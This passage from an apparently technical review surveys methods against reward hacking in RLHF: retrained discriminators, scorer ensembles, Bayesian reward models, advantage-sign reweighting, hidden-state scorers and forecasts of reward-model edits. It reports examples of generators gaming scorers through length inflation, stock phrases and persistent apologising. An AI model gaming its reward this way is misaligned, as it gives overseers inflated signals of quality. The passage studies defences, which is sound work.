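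### A discriminator retrained alongside the generator

An online discriminator, which the developer keeps retraining on the generator's latest output, needs a fixed set of demonstrations but no new human labels. If some feature $z$ occurs with frequency $q_d(z)$ in the demonstrations and $q_g(z)$ in the generator's output, the ideal discriminator gives it a score of

$$D(z) = \frac{q_d(z)}{q_d(z) + q_g(z)}$$

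Retraining the discriminator makes an exploit lose value as it spreads. A stock phrase that occurs in 10% of both the real and the generated texts scores 0.5. If the generator starts using the phrase in 90% of its texts, the phrase's score falls to 0.1, while text without it scores 0.9. A frozen discriminator would keep scoring the phrase at 0.5.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares the two versions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, although the title mentions humans. Half were for adults and half for children. The discriminator used only eight features of an answer: another model's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had already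 trained on the demonstrations with the likelihood loss.

With the discriminator frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC on held-out data, which is the probability that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random answer from the generator, fell to 0.076, averaged over the two audiences. The discriminator could still tell the two apart, but it scored the generator's answer higher about 92% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 would have meant that it could not distinguish them. When the discriminator was retrained during the run, answers averaged 648 tokens by the end and the AUC stayed near 0.54.

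The researchers then compared each generator with the original Qwen model, which had not been trained on the demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged their outputs on 400 prompts for each audience, and the table gives the share of wins, excluding ties.

| Training | Discriminator uses length | Discriminator ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, then frozen discriminator | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Likelihood, then retrained discriminator | 85.8% | 84.6% |

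The 58.1% win rate is lower than the 79.0% that likelihood training alone achieved against the same opponent. The frozen discriminator apparently undid much of what the generator had learned from the demonstrations. In a direct comparison, the generator with the retrained discriminator beat the one with the frozen discriminator 84.2% of the time.

The second column weakens the case for retraining, because the frozen discriminator did almost as well as the retrained one once it ignored length. A developer who knows which feature the generator will exploit can remove it from the discriminator's input. Retraining is useful because it doesn't require that knowledge, but it can only correct for features that the discriminator takes as input.

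The method also did less well on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where its win rate against the original model was 61.8%. Simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings achieved 75.9%.

The critics' complaint about poor references also applies to an online discriminator. It rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, so it discourages improvements on them much as a likelihood term does. Giving it the full text can also cause problems. Wiliński and colleagues cite another 2026 project, VARL, in which discriminators that used whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, while those that used summarised features were more stable.

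### Ensembles and uncertainty

Another repair is to combine several scorers, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three scorers each give ordinary text 0.5, while an exploit gets 0.9 from one and 0.4 from the other two. The exploit's average is 0.57, so it still ranks above ordinary text. If the lowest score is used instead, the exploit gets 0.4 and ranks below it. A less severe rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

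None of these rules helps if all three members give the exploit 0.9. Rentschler and Roberts ran into this problem when they averaged four judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose ensembles reduced exploitation but still rewarded irrelevant features that every member had learned to favour.

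Ono and colleagues also tested an ensemble. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model as a stand-in for true quality. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model rated the generator's text above a human-written reference. The baseline, Dr.GRPO, is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. BSPO changes the scorer's training to make the scorer more robust. The last row is Ono and colleagues' own method.

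| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO, one scorer | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
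| Advantage-sign method | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did better than the single scorer only on the instruction tasks, where ordinary training had made the generators worse. Its members were smaller than the single scorer, so the test compares several small scorers with one larger scorer of similar total size. Most of the ensemble and BSPO results for the larger models come from a single run.

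A single scorer can also represent its own uncertainty. An ordinary reward model multiplies the features of a text by fixed weights and adds up the results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) replaces both the features and the weights with probability distributions. It allows no negative values and pushes most values towards zero, so that incidental features such as length should get little weight.

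They tested this on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately made longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.123, much lower than the 0.488 for an ordinary scorer, though an ideal scorer would give the longer answer in each pair the lower score.

Duan and colleagues also used a scorer of this kind to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two experts compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts and on average preferred the new answer 51% of the time and the old one 31%. One expert favored the new answers by a much smaller margin than the other, 52% to 42%. The comparison shows that training against this scorer helped, but training against an ordinary scorer might have helped too, and the experts did not see answers from a model trained that way.

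### Checking the sign of the advantage

The method in the last row of Ono and colleagues' table leaves the scorer as it is and changes how much weight each score gets in training. They assume that exploitation often begins when the scorer gives a bad text a positive advantage, so that training makes the text more probable instead of less. Their method measures how small a change to the scorer would reverse the advantage's sign.

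A reward model usually computes its score in a final layer, as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a list of features of the text and $w$ the weights. If $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the samples for a prompt, the advantage of sample $j$ is $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$. The smallest change to $w$ that brings it to zero has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\lvert A_j \rvert}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

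The trainer then multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.3, but the first is at distance 1 from the average features and the second at distance 6. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks to 0.2 and the second becomes −0.3. A high score therefore counts for less when the text is unusual for its group, as an exploit often is at first.

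The rule's symmetry seems to be a weakness, because an unusual answer with an advantage of −0.3 would get +0.3, and training would reinforce a text that the scorer had marked down. Such reversals are not rare, since Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen share of the samples in each batch changes sign, 40% in one set of runs.

Even so, the method beat Dr.GRPO in five of the six columns. Its lead ranged from 39 points for the smallest model to about 1 point for the largest summariser, and it trailed by 0.9 points in the remaining column. It helped most when the scorer had few comparisons to learn from. On one task, its final gold score was higher than Dr.GRPO's peak, so it improved on what stopping Dr.GRPO early could have achieved. However, the researchers chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, and a developer would have no gold model.

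### Using the generator's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a scorer that had learned to give high marks to answers containing apologies. The generator learned to apologise persistently, and the training run collapsed. This case illustrates the problem but did not test their solution, R2M.

R2M gives the scorer a second input, the generator's hidden states, which are the internal values the generator computes as it processes a text. These seem to differ between exploitative and normal answers. When the researchers sorted answers by hand, the average similarity of the hidden states was 0.67 among exploitative answers, 0.75 among normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. After each update of the generator, R2M retrains the small part of the scorer that combines the hidden states with the text. This takes little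 computation because most of the scorer stays fixed.

The baselines were RLOO and GRPO with a frozen scorer. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length. For the summaries, GPT-4 chose between the generator's text and the reference.

| Task and generator | RLOO | RLOO with R2M | GRPO | GRPO with R2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2.5 3B | 21.9% | 24.8% | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | 28.4% | 34.5% | 29.5% | 35.6% |
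| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 75.3% | 81.6% | 75.2% | 81.0% |

The gains are consistent, and the hidden states seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the Llama model's result with RLOO fell to 25.4%, below the result with the frozen scorer.

R2M's weak point is that its new labels come from the scorer's own scores. For each prompt, it labels the highest-scoring answer as better and the lowest-scoring answer as worse, and no person or independent model checks these labels. If the highest-scoring answer is the one full of apologies, the update trains the scorer to favour it even more. R2M may make a mostly correct scorer more consistent, but it has no direct way to detect when a high-scoring answer is bad.

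### Predicting the effects of a repair

A repair can also shift the exploitation to another feature. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model favoured headers, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. In two versions that favoured headers less and summaries more, the answers grew much longer instead, and 48% and 30% of them, respectively, hit the length limit.

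They show how to predict such shifts with a version of the Price equation. The developer samples texts from the current generator and scores them with the old and the new scorer. A feature should become more common if the texts that have it tend to gain more in score from the change than other answers to the same prompt. In 54 training runs, leaving out the two versions with runaway length, this method correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent and explained 82% of their size.

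Predicting whether a repair reduces exploitation is harder. Wang and colleagues measured exploitation as the gap between the scorer's reward and the score from stronger models. Their forecast ranked the repairs almost perfectly over the first 30 steps. By step 200 the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, so a short trial run can lead to the wrong choice of repair, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

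### Repairs combined with a likelihood or KL term

The studies by Wiliński, Huang, Ono, and Wang and their respective colleagues restrained the generator with a KL penalty. Gauthier and colleagues included this penalty in their theory, but in their language-model test they trained the generator to imitate the best of its own eight answers. None of the five studies used a likelihood loss on reference texts during reinforcement learning, although Wiliński and colleagues applied one beforehand.

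Few examples include a likelihood term. Hosking and Riedel combined one with an online discriminator, and people found the resulting questions less fluent than those generated before reinforcement learning. Wiliński and colleagues also mention energy-based fine-tuning, a 2026 method that rewards a generator for matching the features of demonstrations and keeps the likelihood loss in its objective.

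The critics' claim that a repaired scorer makes the likelihood term unnecessary therefore remains largely untested. The closest evidence comes from Ono and colleagues, who varied the strength of the KL penalty with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their method did better than Dr.GRPO at penalty strengths of 0.005 and 0.01, but the gold score collapsed with both methods at 0.001.
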